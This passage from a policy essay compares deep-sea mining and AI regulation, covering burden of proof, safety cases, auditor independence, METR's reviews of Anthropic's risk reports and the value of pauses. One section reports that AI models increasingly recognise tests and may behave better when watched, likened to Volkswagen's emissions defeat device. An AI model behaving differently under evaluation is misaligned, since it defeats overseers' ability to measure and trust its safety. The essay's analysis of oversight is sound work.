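Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a firmer position in December 2024. He argued that governments should depart from the existing regulatory regime only once they understood the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems, and that discussion of those risks was still largely research questions and hypotheticals. His rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new regulation. Researchers have since run trials of marginal risk, but a result as uncertain as the novice trial's would satisfy neither him nor someone who wanted developers to prove that their models were safe.

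The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection, that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI are meaningless. In a 2024 essay they considered three possible sources for such an estimate. Nothing similar has happened, so there are no past frequencies to use. There is no established theory to derive one from. Forecasters' personal judgements vary enormously and can't be checked against a track record. They concluded that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of figures that reasonable people can reject.

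If they are right, nobody can do the break-even calculation for these risks, but that doesn't mean the regulator should grant the permit. An unknown probability is no more evidence of safety than of danger, so the outcome again depends on who carries the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on the state, on the principle that governments owe people a justification for coercing them. People exposed to a deployment they never agreed to might feel they are owed one too. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also has little force against calculations about triage errors or car crashes, where past frequencies exist or someone could collect them.

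Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can stop anyone from gathering it. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after users found in 2023 that its Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to avoid written records of possible dangers, because a court may later see them, so the evidence may never exist unless regulators require such records.

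They also warn against being reassured by a clean record, and cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

Casper and colleagues' historical comparison is less convincing. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without reasonably positive evidence. By then scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was casting doubt on it. For many AI risks, such evidence is missing. Some companies may still welcome the delay, but the tobacco case doesn't show that their doubts are unfounded.

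The most useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information with relatively little burden.

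Stated this way, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, and their later statements have narrowed the gap. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors wrote that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence, and supported more transparency and protection for outside researchers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a policy goal, though they still opposed restricting powerful models to a few approved developers.

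California has acted similarly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024, saying the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. A year later he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

A permit scheme is harder to fit into this compromise. A duty to measure a baseline before deployment looks like process regulation, since it is meant to produce information. But if the measurement takes a year, the developer can't release its system for that year, and most developers would consider that a highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues defend process rules largely because they burden developers little. That defence works if the baseline takes a few months of counting triage errors, but not if the study takes longer than the model's useful life.

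### When refusing is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that regulation and delay carry risks too, so a rule against every action that might do serious harm forbids every option. A regulator following that rule could neither permit a new medicine, which could have fatal side effects, nor refuse it, since patients could die without it. Sunstein argued that people miss this problem because they focus on some dangers and neglect others, and tend to pay more attention to new dangers than to familiar ones.

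Suppose that hospitals using the triage system would miss 30 gravely ill patients a year, and that nurses working without it miss between 10 and 50. Permitting the system might then add 20 missed patients a year, so a strict regulator must refuse it. But refusing it might also mean 20 more missed patients a year than permitting it, so the regulator must not refuse it either. Sunstein's objection succeeds completely here, because without a baseline the two dangers are equally credible and a strict rule forbids both choices.

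In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replied that a properly stated principle requires precautions to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also rule it out. For efficiency, the regulator should prefer the consistent precautions with the smallest harmful side effects. To apply the principle, the regulator first has to specify how serious a harm must be and how much evidence of it is enough. It then uses the same thresholds for the harms of regulating.

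By Steel's test, banning the triage system is inconsistent. The ban relies on the possibility that the system would miss 20 extra patients, but the only evidence for this is the range of 10 to 50, which also supports an equal harm from the ban. The regulator could instead let the hospitals run the system alongside the nurses and treat patients as urgent if either the system or a nurse classifies them that way. That should miss fewer patients than the nurses alone. It would also send more people into the urgent queue, where they might delay one another, so the regulator would have to check that harm against the same thresholds. If the delays proved minor, the regulator could consistently use the principle to justify this precaution.

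Steel's reply therefore saves the principle from contradiction, but it doesn't show which risk is greater. If, under the chosen thresholds, every available option might cause serious harm, the regulator has to change the thresholds or look for another option. Efficiency also requires some estimate of side effects, and these may have no baseline either.

Lawyers use "proportionality" differently. *Implementing the Precautionary Approach for Seabed Mining* (Makgill, Jaeckel and MacMaster, 2024) says a precautionary measure should be effective in achieving an environmental goal and no more restrictive than necessary. A ban could pass that test and still fail Steel's if its side effects were as bad as the harm it prevented, so an AI regulator would do well to apply both. The paper adds that how much risk to accept is a value judgement, which science can inform but not settle.

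The objection is weaker when the stakes are lopsided. If refusing a permit would forgo a benefit of 10 and granting it might cause a harm of 1,000, both options carry a risk, but granting the permit is more dangerous. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The argument then depends on whether the stakes are in fact lopsided. A developer may say that its model will speed up the search for cancer treatments, in which case refusing the permit would forgo a benefit far greater than 10.

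The regulator should ask whether refusing a licence would mean losing that benefit. Seabed miners make a similar argument when they say that mining nodules would do less damage than mining on land. Berman and colleagues report that critics reply that mining companies would probably do both. If so, refusing to allow seabed mining would not add to the damage on land. Likewise, if doctors can already use another model that is nearly as good, patients would lose little from a refusal of the new one, though the refusal may also prevent little misuse.

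*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses precaution to argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on its probability. But such a general duty wouldn't determine whether a regulator should grant a particular permit, and most applications, including the triage system, have no plausible connection with extinction.

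### Rules that a regulator could apply

One workable rule is to require stronger proof from the applicant when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo. For a triage system that hospitals can switch off, the applicant might have to show only that the system is more likely than not to do better than the nurses. For a powerful model with publicly downloadable weights, the applicant might have to show that catastrophic misuse is very improbable. Raman and colleagues recommend a related approach, in which regulators and companies set risk limits with a safety margin for errors in the estimates.

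Critics can raise the standard simply by imagining a worse disaster. If the possible loss is a million times the benefit, the applicant has to show a 99.9999 per cent chance of avoiding it, which no test could establish. The rule then becomes a ban, which a legislature should enact explicitly if it wants one. To keep speculation from raising the standard, the regulator can require some initial evidence before the heavier burden applies, as Weeramantry did and as the Seabed Disputes Chamber did with its "plausible indications". A laboratory test in which the model helped people with a dangerous task would qualify, but a merely conceivable scenario would not.

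Some people would also adjust the burden to the applicant's resources. The Chamber accepted that precaution may demand more of developed states than of developing ones, depending on their scientific and technical capability. But it insisted that their general responsibilities be equal, because companies might otherwise set up in whichever country had the weakest controls. Similarly, if smaller AI developers faced a lighter burden, a large one could apply through a small subsidiary, so the regulator should look at who controls the applicant.

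A milder rule requires the applicant to produce evidence but not to prove safety. Lawyers call the first duty a burden of production and the second a burden of persuasion. The triage company would have to supply test results, a count of the nurses' errors and a list of what remained unknown. The regulator would reject an incomplete application, but would have to grant a complete one unless the evidence showed unacceptable harm. This rule deals with Weeramantry's problem of hidden information without punishing applicants for uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

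But an application can be complete and still describe a dangerous project. In March 2025, campaigners from the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition complained that the ISA's Commission checks the impact assessments for exploration tests only for completeness, accuracy and statistical reliability, and not against a standard such as preventing harm. NOAA's finding that The Metals Company's application was "fully compliant" likewise meant only that the company had supplied the required information. Requiring evidence works only if the regulator also judges what the evidence shows, and the regulator still needs a rule for cases where the evidence is insufficient.

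A third possibility is to ask the applicant for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the *Piper Alpha* platform killed 167 people. The applicant states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the hospitals, the main claim might be that the system will miss no more gravely ill patients than the nurses do now. One smaller claim would cover the system's accuracy on past patients, and another whether nurses notice and correct its mistakes. Setting out the argument this way makes it obvious that there is no evidence of how many gravely ill patients the nurses miss now.

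*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments that a developer of advanced AI might make. The simplest is that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Others are that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could do harm. The argument from inability has an advantage when there is no baseline, because a model that can't help anyone with a dangerous task adds almost nothing to the danger, however common that kind of harm already was. As models grow more capable, developers can no longer make this argument and must show that their safeguards work.

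A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A permit applicant has an even stronger motive to assume that its own system is safe.

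The three rules lead to different results when the evidence says only that the chance of harm is between 0 and 5 per cent, and the break-even point is 1 per cent:

| Rule | Who loses? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's burden grows with the stakes | The applicant | Critics can exaggerate the possible loss. |
| The applicant produces evidence, and the regulator must show harm | The regulator | A complete file may describe a dangerous project. |
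| The applicant submits a safety case | Whoever carries the burden on its main claim | A tidy argument can hide weak evidence. |

A safety case is a way of organising evidence, so it can't replace a burden of proof, but it would work well with either of the others. For reversible deployments with moderate stakes, a duty to produce evidence is probably enough, while the regulator has to show harm. For deployments that might do grave or permanent damage, the burden of proof should fall on the applicant once there are plausible indications of that damage, and a safety case is a sensible way to meet it.

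The regulator also needs to decide in advance what to assume about missing facts. Jaeckel recommends such rules for experts facing particular kinds of uncertainty, so that they don't have to make political choices case by case. One good rule would be to assume the plausible value least favourable to the applicant when the applicant could have measured something and chose not to. If the hospitals never count the nurses' errors, the regulator would assume that the nurses miss 10 patients a year, and a system that misses 30 would fail. Hospitals that believe the true figure is nearer 40 would have a strong reason to count. Those that suspect it is 10 might not bother, but the regulator would be right to refuse them. The rule would be unfair for a harm that nobody knows how to measure, since the applicant could do nothing to change the assumption.

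## Checking evidence that the applicant supplies

If a rule requires applicants to produce evidence, they become the regulator's main source of information about their own projects. Hospitals that want the triage system would gain from a high count of the nurses' errors, because the system would look better by comparison. They could get a high count without lying, by including doubtful cases. Suppose senior doctors re-rank a thousand patients and find 12 whom the nurses plainly missed, plus 25 doubtful cases. The baseline is 12 without the doubtful cases and 37 with them. A system that misses 30 such patients would pass only if the doubtful cases were counted.

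A mining company, by contrast, gains from a baseline so sparse that no later loss of animals would be statistically significant. Before checking a study, a regulator should therefore work out which errors would help the applicant, and look hardest for those.

### Who samples the seabed

Contractors collect most of the data on the areas they want to mine, since few other people have a reason to send a ship there. They decide where, when and how many cores to take. Under the ISA's exploration regulations, a contractor that applies to mine also proposes the areas that will stay unmined for comparison. That choice can greatly change the estimate of harm. In the earlier example, a fall of 40 animals per square metre at the mined site and 10 at the control implied a loss of 30 from mining. If the contractor had picked a control site where numbers happened to fall by 30, the estimated loss from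 the same mine would have been only 10.

The Commission can't easily spot such choices if it doesn't know which comparisons a contractor planned to make, so Eriksen's complaint in July that many contractors had not explained how their studies would produce a baseline matters for trust as well as quality. Uneven sampling raises a similar worry, because contractors have good commercial reasons to concentrate on the richest nodule fields and may take fewer cores from the poorer ground that might serve as a control.

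The ISA's main safeguard is openness. The Convention doesn't let contractors treat data needed for environmental rules as proprietary, except for equipment designs, and in 2019 the ISA opened its DeepData database to the public. This made it possible for Muriel Rabone and colleagues to review the biological records in 2023. They found extensive duplication, no unique identifiers for records, and many problems with species names. Duplicates can make a baseline look more precise than it is. If ten cores appear twice, an analyst who takes them for twenty will calculate a sampling error about 30 per cent too small. Rabone and colleagues also found that the data had improved a lot after the ISA began sharing them through a global database of ocean life in 2021.

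Contractors can fairly reply that they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on surveys that nobody else was offering to fund on that scale. Some contractors, such as Germany's geological survey and France's ocean research institute, are public bodies. The Metals Company paid for the collector study that found 37 per cent fewer animals in the machine's tracks. A regulator that rejected all contractor-funded evidence would know very little about the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

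Independent scientists can measure the effects of an applicant's test. In 2021 the Belgian company GSR tested a nodule collector in the Pacific's Clarion-Clipperton Zone while scientists from MiningImpact, a publicly funded European project, monitored the effects from another ship. But the scientists depended on GSR's timetable and cooperation, and on research grants that might not be available for the next trial.

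Spot checks are cheaper. If a share f of a contractor's records is wrong, and an outside specialist re-examines k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 per cent of the records were wrong, 60 random checks would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. A second laboratory could re-identify 60 animals from a collection of thousands in a small fraction of the time the original work took, provided the contractor had kept the specimens. Spot checks catch careless or invented records, but they don't reveal a badly chosen control site, because every record from it may be accurate.

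### What METR could see at Anthropic

AI developers have even more control over the evidence because they build the system and usually choose the tests. The best-documented attempts to check a developer's case are METR's reviews of Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case. The part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, breaks the argument into numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The company concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

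In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

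A regulator will often have to accept a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. A seabed survey with too few cores may still be right that mining did no damage. METR's agreement also doesn't carry over to the next model. A judgement that rests on a model's limited capabilities stops being valid as capabilities grow, and the case then depends on its weaker parts.

METR had reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model. The questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own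 tests of the model.

An evaluator can have extensive access to a developer's evidence while the public sees little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw extensive private data and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason, but outsiders still have to take METR's reading of the evidence largely on trust. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR pilot with four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. There, METR could say that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

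The research speed-up also shows how much a summary can leave out without being false. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In private, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. "Less than 2" and "about 2, give or take" are both defensible summaries of these estimates, but a regulator would react to them differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

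Anthropic has since promised better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not veto what METR published and could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic could still redact anything non-public from the November assessment, published three weeks later, so the narrower terms have not yet been shown to work.

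Some critics think better terms would not be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of those companies' staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR's published criticism is decent evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about access is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks, but a bank can't revoke its supervisors' access.

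### When the system can recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, whereas animals in a box core do not change their behaviour because a biologist is counting them. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, and that models are increasingly able to recognise that they are being tested.

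Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have done the same thing anyway. To find cases where it made a difference, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and had a second model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the situation is not real. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

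A model that recognises tests can distort a pre-release baseline. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of all other tasks. If it recognises half of its tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent. Its successor behaves identically in real use but recognises 90 per cent of tests, so it scores 0.1 per cent and looks five times safer. Once the successor is released, its misbehaviour appears to jump tenfold, and the regulator may look for a cause in the hospitals or the users even though the model has not changed.

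Car regulators have faced a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen installed software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions as they drove the cars. An AI system may behave differently under test even if nobody intends to cheat, so its regulator also needs to check test scores against records of ordinary use.

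### Four remedies and their price

Any expert may have a conflict of interest, including those who advise on the rules. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had company ties that the article did not list. These ties don't make their argument wrong, but legislators reading it would have wanted to know about them. A regulator should at least ask for disclosure, and four stronger remedies are available.

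| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant registers its protocol before testing | Some weeks of planning | The applicant can still plan an easy test. |
| A levy on applicants pays for independent studies | Money, including from applicants with good data | The researchers still need access to the site or the model. |
| The regulator assigns the auditor | Fees, and the applicant's loss of control | Few people are qualified, and many have industry ties. |
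| The applicant publishes its raw data | Risks to privacy, trade secrets and security | Outsiders can analyse only what the applicant collected. |

The best evidence for registration comes from medicine. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what later appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies or researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and wrote up 11 in a way that suggested a positive result. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded. The FDA knew the true figure was 51 per cent because it had a list of the trials that was made before anyone had seen the results. Without such a list, an AI regulator can't know whether a developer ran one set of tests or submitted the best of twenty.

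The strongest evidence for assigned auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once and later added bonuses for accuracy, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the assignment alone.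 It also dealt with pollution, which any competent technician can measure, whereas there is no equivalent instrument for misalignment. An assigned auditor who didn't know how AI tests go wrong might be less useful than a well-informed one with ties to the company.

A levy would fund independent research without relying on anyone's goodwill. By 2024, contractors' baseline studies had cost an average of about $1.5 million per cruise. A levy of 5 per cent on their total spending would have paid for 13 extra cruises, run by scientists with no stake in the result. The United States has had a similar arrangement for air pollution since 1980, when the government and the car industry began jointly funding the Health Effects Institute.

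The institute's work also suggests a way to check data that can't safely be published. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles to early deaths. The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, so they gave the data to a team chosen by the institute, which largely confirmed the result in 2000. An AI developer could do the same with users' conversations or the details of its training.

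Full publication is better still, where it is possible. Stewart and colleagues published their counts, so anyone can redo the comparison with the control sites. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outside evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Scientists with no connection to the industry could then form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

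Registration is cheap enough that a regulator could require it of everyone, along with spot checks. Assigned auditors and a levy make more sense for deployments that could do grave or permanent harm. A government could also do the testing itself. The UK government says its AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment. Government testing prevents applicants from choosing their examiner, but the state has to compete with the companies to hire testers.

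### The December deadline for auditors

The American government has chosen a lighter measure. In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

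This deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the audit need not be finished or published by then. The companies hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that missed the date might be embarrassed but would not need anyone's permission to release its next model. The pledge could still be useful to a future regulator, because auditors who have spent a year inside these companies will know what to ask for.

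### Questions for any applicant's study

The earlier checklist tests whether a baseline is large and long enough for its purpose. A regulator also has to decide how far to believe the people who produced it, and can ask the following of a seabed survey or an AI evaluation:

- Who chose the sites, tests and comparison groups, and had they seen any results when they chose? A dated protocol settles this quickly.
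- What else did the applicant measure? The regulator needs a list of every study the applicant started, including those it abandoned.
- Could the study have produced a result that hurt the application? If the applicant can't describe such a result, the study wasn't much of a test.
- How did the researchers treat missing answers and doubtful cases, and does the conclusion survive if they treat them the other way?
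- Who could delay, change or block publication? A right of veto matters even if nobody used it, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more gently.
- What did the outside reviewer not see, and would it have affected the conclusion?
- Could the system, or the people operating it, tell that a test was under way? Crews may drive a mining machine more carefully during a trial too.
- Can someone with no stake in the result repeat part of the work, using specimens, logs or a copy of the model that the applicant has kept?

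## Choosing whether to pause, refuse or go ahead

Even if an applicant's study answers all of these questions satisfactorily, the regulator may still not know whether the activity does harm. If the regulator has to decide today, the burden of proof determines who loses. But it can often wait, which makes sense if somebody is likely to find the answer in the meantime.

### Refusals, pauses and bans

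A refusal applies only to one application. If a regulator rejects the hospital group's triage system, the group can improve it and apply again, and other companies can still apply to sell theirs. A pause, or moratorium, stops the regulator from issuing any permits of a certain kind, however good the application.

Some pauses end on a date. Ten parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, have agreed not to fish commercially in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years from 2021, with five-year extensions unless one of them objects. Other pauses last until certain conditions hold. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 62 to 28 for a non-binding resolution against exploiting the international seabed until an international regime governed it. A ban has no end date or conditions for lifting it, although the governments that impose it can reverse it.

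Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron (2025), in *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?*, use such precedents to classify the proposals for the seabed. They distinguish a formal moratorium, which ends when an agreed process finds that the stated conditions hold, from a looser "precautionary pause", which ends whenever enough governments are willing. In August 2024, by their count, 32 countries opposed the start of mining: 25 wanted a precautionary pause, six a moratorium, and only France a ban. Governments don't use the terms consistently, but most seem to have asked for a precautionary pause, whose end is less clearly defined than a moratorium's.

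Supporters of a pause already have part of what they want. The ISA's Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so a single member can block them, and in 2023 the Council declared that nobody should mine without rules. These protections are weak, because the two-year rule may oblige the Council to consider an application anyway, and the ISA can't stop a company from applying to the United States instead.

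### The case for a seabed pause

The most persuasive legal argument Berman and colleagues make for a moratorium is that mining permits would be hard to tighten once granted. The Convention gives contractors security of tenure. If the ISA later adopted stricter rules, they would apply only to new contracts, and it could change an existing contract only if all the parties agreed.

Suppose the ISA approved a mine in 2028, and scientists found in 2033 that drifting mud was killing animals 50 kilometres away. The ISA could protect the seabed from future mines more easily than from this one. It could suspend or end the contract if the company broke the rules, and it could issue emergency orders against serious harm, but it would struggle to stop a company that kept to its original terms while causing lesser damage. This is an argument against starting now and adapting as the ISA learns, but also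 an argument for writing contracts that allow for later changes.

Waiting may also have few drawbacks, and the nodules will still be there afterwards. Singh and colleagues point out that the largest land-based mining companies haven't invested in seabed mining, and that one of them, Rio Tinto, said in 2023 that it didn't currently support it. Metal prices in general weren't rising as one would expect before a shortage, and some battery makers were moving away from cobalt. Singh and colleagues infer that a short pause would have little effect on the shift to renewable energy, but leave open the effect of a long one.

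The Pew Charitable Trusts campaigns for a moratorium to allow time to gather data on long-term effects, write enforceable rules and build a body able to enforce them. So far the ISA has supervised only exploration. If mining began, it would have to license and regulate the miners and collect royalties from them, jobs that national governments usually give to separate agencies. An organisation that depends on royalties has a motive to approve mines, even with a perfect baseline.

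### The case against it

Nauru told the Assembly in July 2026 that the precautionary approach is not a licence for indefinite prohibition. The treaties partly support this view. The Convention refers to developing the seabed's resources, and the 1994 agreement says that a contractor whose exploration contract expires "shall apply" to mine unless it gets an extension. Companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on surveys with a view to mining.

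Singh and colleagues reply that the Convention lets a contractor apply for a mining permit but doesn't entitle it to one, and that the ISA could protect contractors during a pause by extending their exploration contracts. Two of the three advise governments on seabed mining, including some that want a pause. The law probably allows a pause, but it is harder to show that the law requires one, and no international court has said that it does. The Convention requires the Council to close areas to mining where "substantial evidence" indicates a risk of serious harm, which puts the burden of proof on those who want an area closed. Missing data alone might not meet that test.

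The US delegation warned in July that excessive delay and broad moratoriums also carry risks, because they leave the supply of important minerals controlled by a few suppliers. Singh and colleagues accept that a pause could increase the danger of near-monopolies, but they think markets can adjust. After China restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2010, prices rose sharply and mines in other countries reopened. Molycorp, the American company that owned one of these mines, went bankrupt after prices fell again. Markets did adjust, but this example gives little reason to rely on them to do so cheaply.

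Recent events have most strengthened the objection that finished rules are the best defence against mining outside the ISA. In March 2026, ISA Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho said that a completed mining code would make the American route less attractive to companies, according to Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*. Julian Jackson of Pew answered that it was reasonable for rules on a new and inherently destructive industry to take a long time.

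Carvalho's argument is convincing for companies that need the goodwill of ISA members, for instance because they want to process nodules in a member state. It is less convincing for companies in a hurry, such as The Metals Company, which went to NOAA because it wanted a permit. A finished code would win these companies back only if it gave them a realistic chance of getting a permit soon, and they would still have a reason to leave if it demanded three more years of baseline data.

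The two camps' positions are more compatible than they sound. None of the countries that Singh and colleagues list wanted to stop work on the code, and some of them, such as Chile, Costa Rica and Fiji, led parts of the negotiations. The ISA could finish the code and still delay the first permit. Uganda would presumably object, since it told the Assembly that the rules are meant to enable mining, not defer it indefinitely. But if the code stated what evidence a miner needs, the delay would at least no longer be indefinite.

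### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has value when a decision cannot be undone and better information may arrive later. A simple comparison of average benefits and losses leaves this value out.

Suppose an activity would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a permanent loss of 150 whenever it starts. Permitting it now is worth, on average,

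10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

This is more than zero, so a regulator that had to choose between permission now and refusal for ever should grant the permit. But suppose it can wait for one period. If researchers find out the truth in that time, the regulator permits the activity if it is harmless and refuses it if it isn't. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

If the regulator learns nothing during the pause, it faces the same risk with only one period of benefit left. Permission would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it refuses, and the pause is worth 0. If q is the chance of learning the truth, a pause is worth 9q on average. This is more than the 5 from going ahead immediately only when q is above about 56 per cent.

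Uncertainty is therefore not enough to justify a pause. A regulator that saw only a 40 per cent chance of learning anything would do better to permit the activity at once. The result is also very sensitive to the chance of harm:

| Chance of harm | Value of permitting now | Value of a pause if the truth comes out | Chance of learning needed for a pause to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.5 | Never better |
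| 8% | 8 | 9.2 | 87% |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| 12% | 2 | 8.8 | 23% |
| 15% | −2.5 | 8.5 | Any chance at all |

Without a baseline, a regulator may know only that the chance of harm is between 5 and 15 per cent. It could then justify anything from granting permission immediately to pausing even if the pause is unlikely to produce an answer.

Real studies also make mistakes. Suppose a study always finishes on time but has the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting real harm and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Sometimes it will clear a harmful activity, and sometimes it will block a harmless one. The pause is then worth

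0.9 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (10 − 150) = 5.75

which is barely better than going ahead. With a 95 per cent chance of detecting harm, the figure rises to 7.85. A pause that pays for too few sediment cores may hardly be worth having.

The example assumes that waiting uses up one of only two periods in which the activity could be useful. That is roughly right for an AI model that will be obsolete in two years, but wrong for nodules, because a mine that opens five years late can still produce the same metal. If the full benefit of 20 is postponed rather than reduced, a pause is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 if we learn the truth and still 5 if we don't, before subtracting any losses from the delay. In this respect, the case for waiting is much stronger for the seabed than for most AI systems.

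It also matters whether the regulator can stop the harm. Suppose the loss of 150 builds up evenly, at 75 per period, and hospitals can switch the system off. If a period of use reveals the truth, permitting now is worth

(10 − 0.1 × 75) + 0.9 × 10 = 11.5

which is more than even the most successful pause could offer. But use will reveal the truth only if there is a baseline to compare it with. Without one, permission is still worth 5. A pause of a quarter of a period, long enough to count the nurses' errors, would give up only about 0.6 of the 11.5. For a deployment like the triage system, a short pause to measure followed by permission is better than either a long pause or none.

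### Whether a pause produces knowledge

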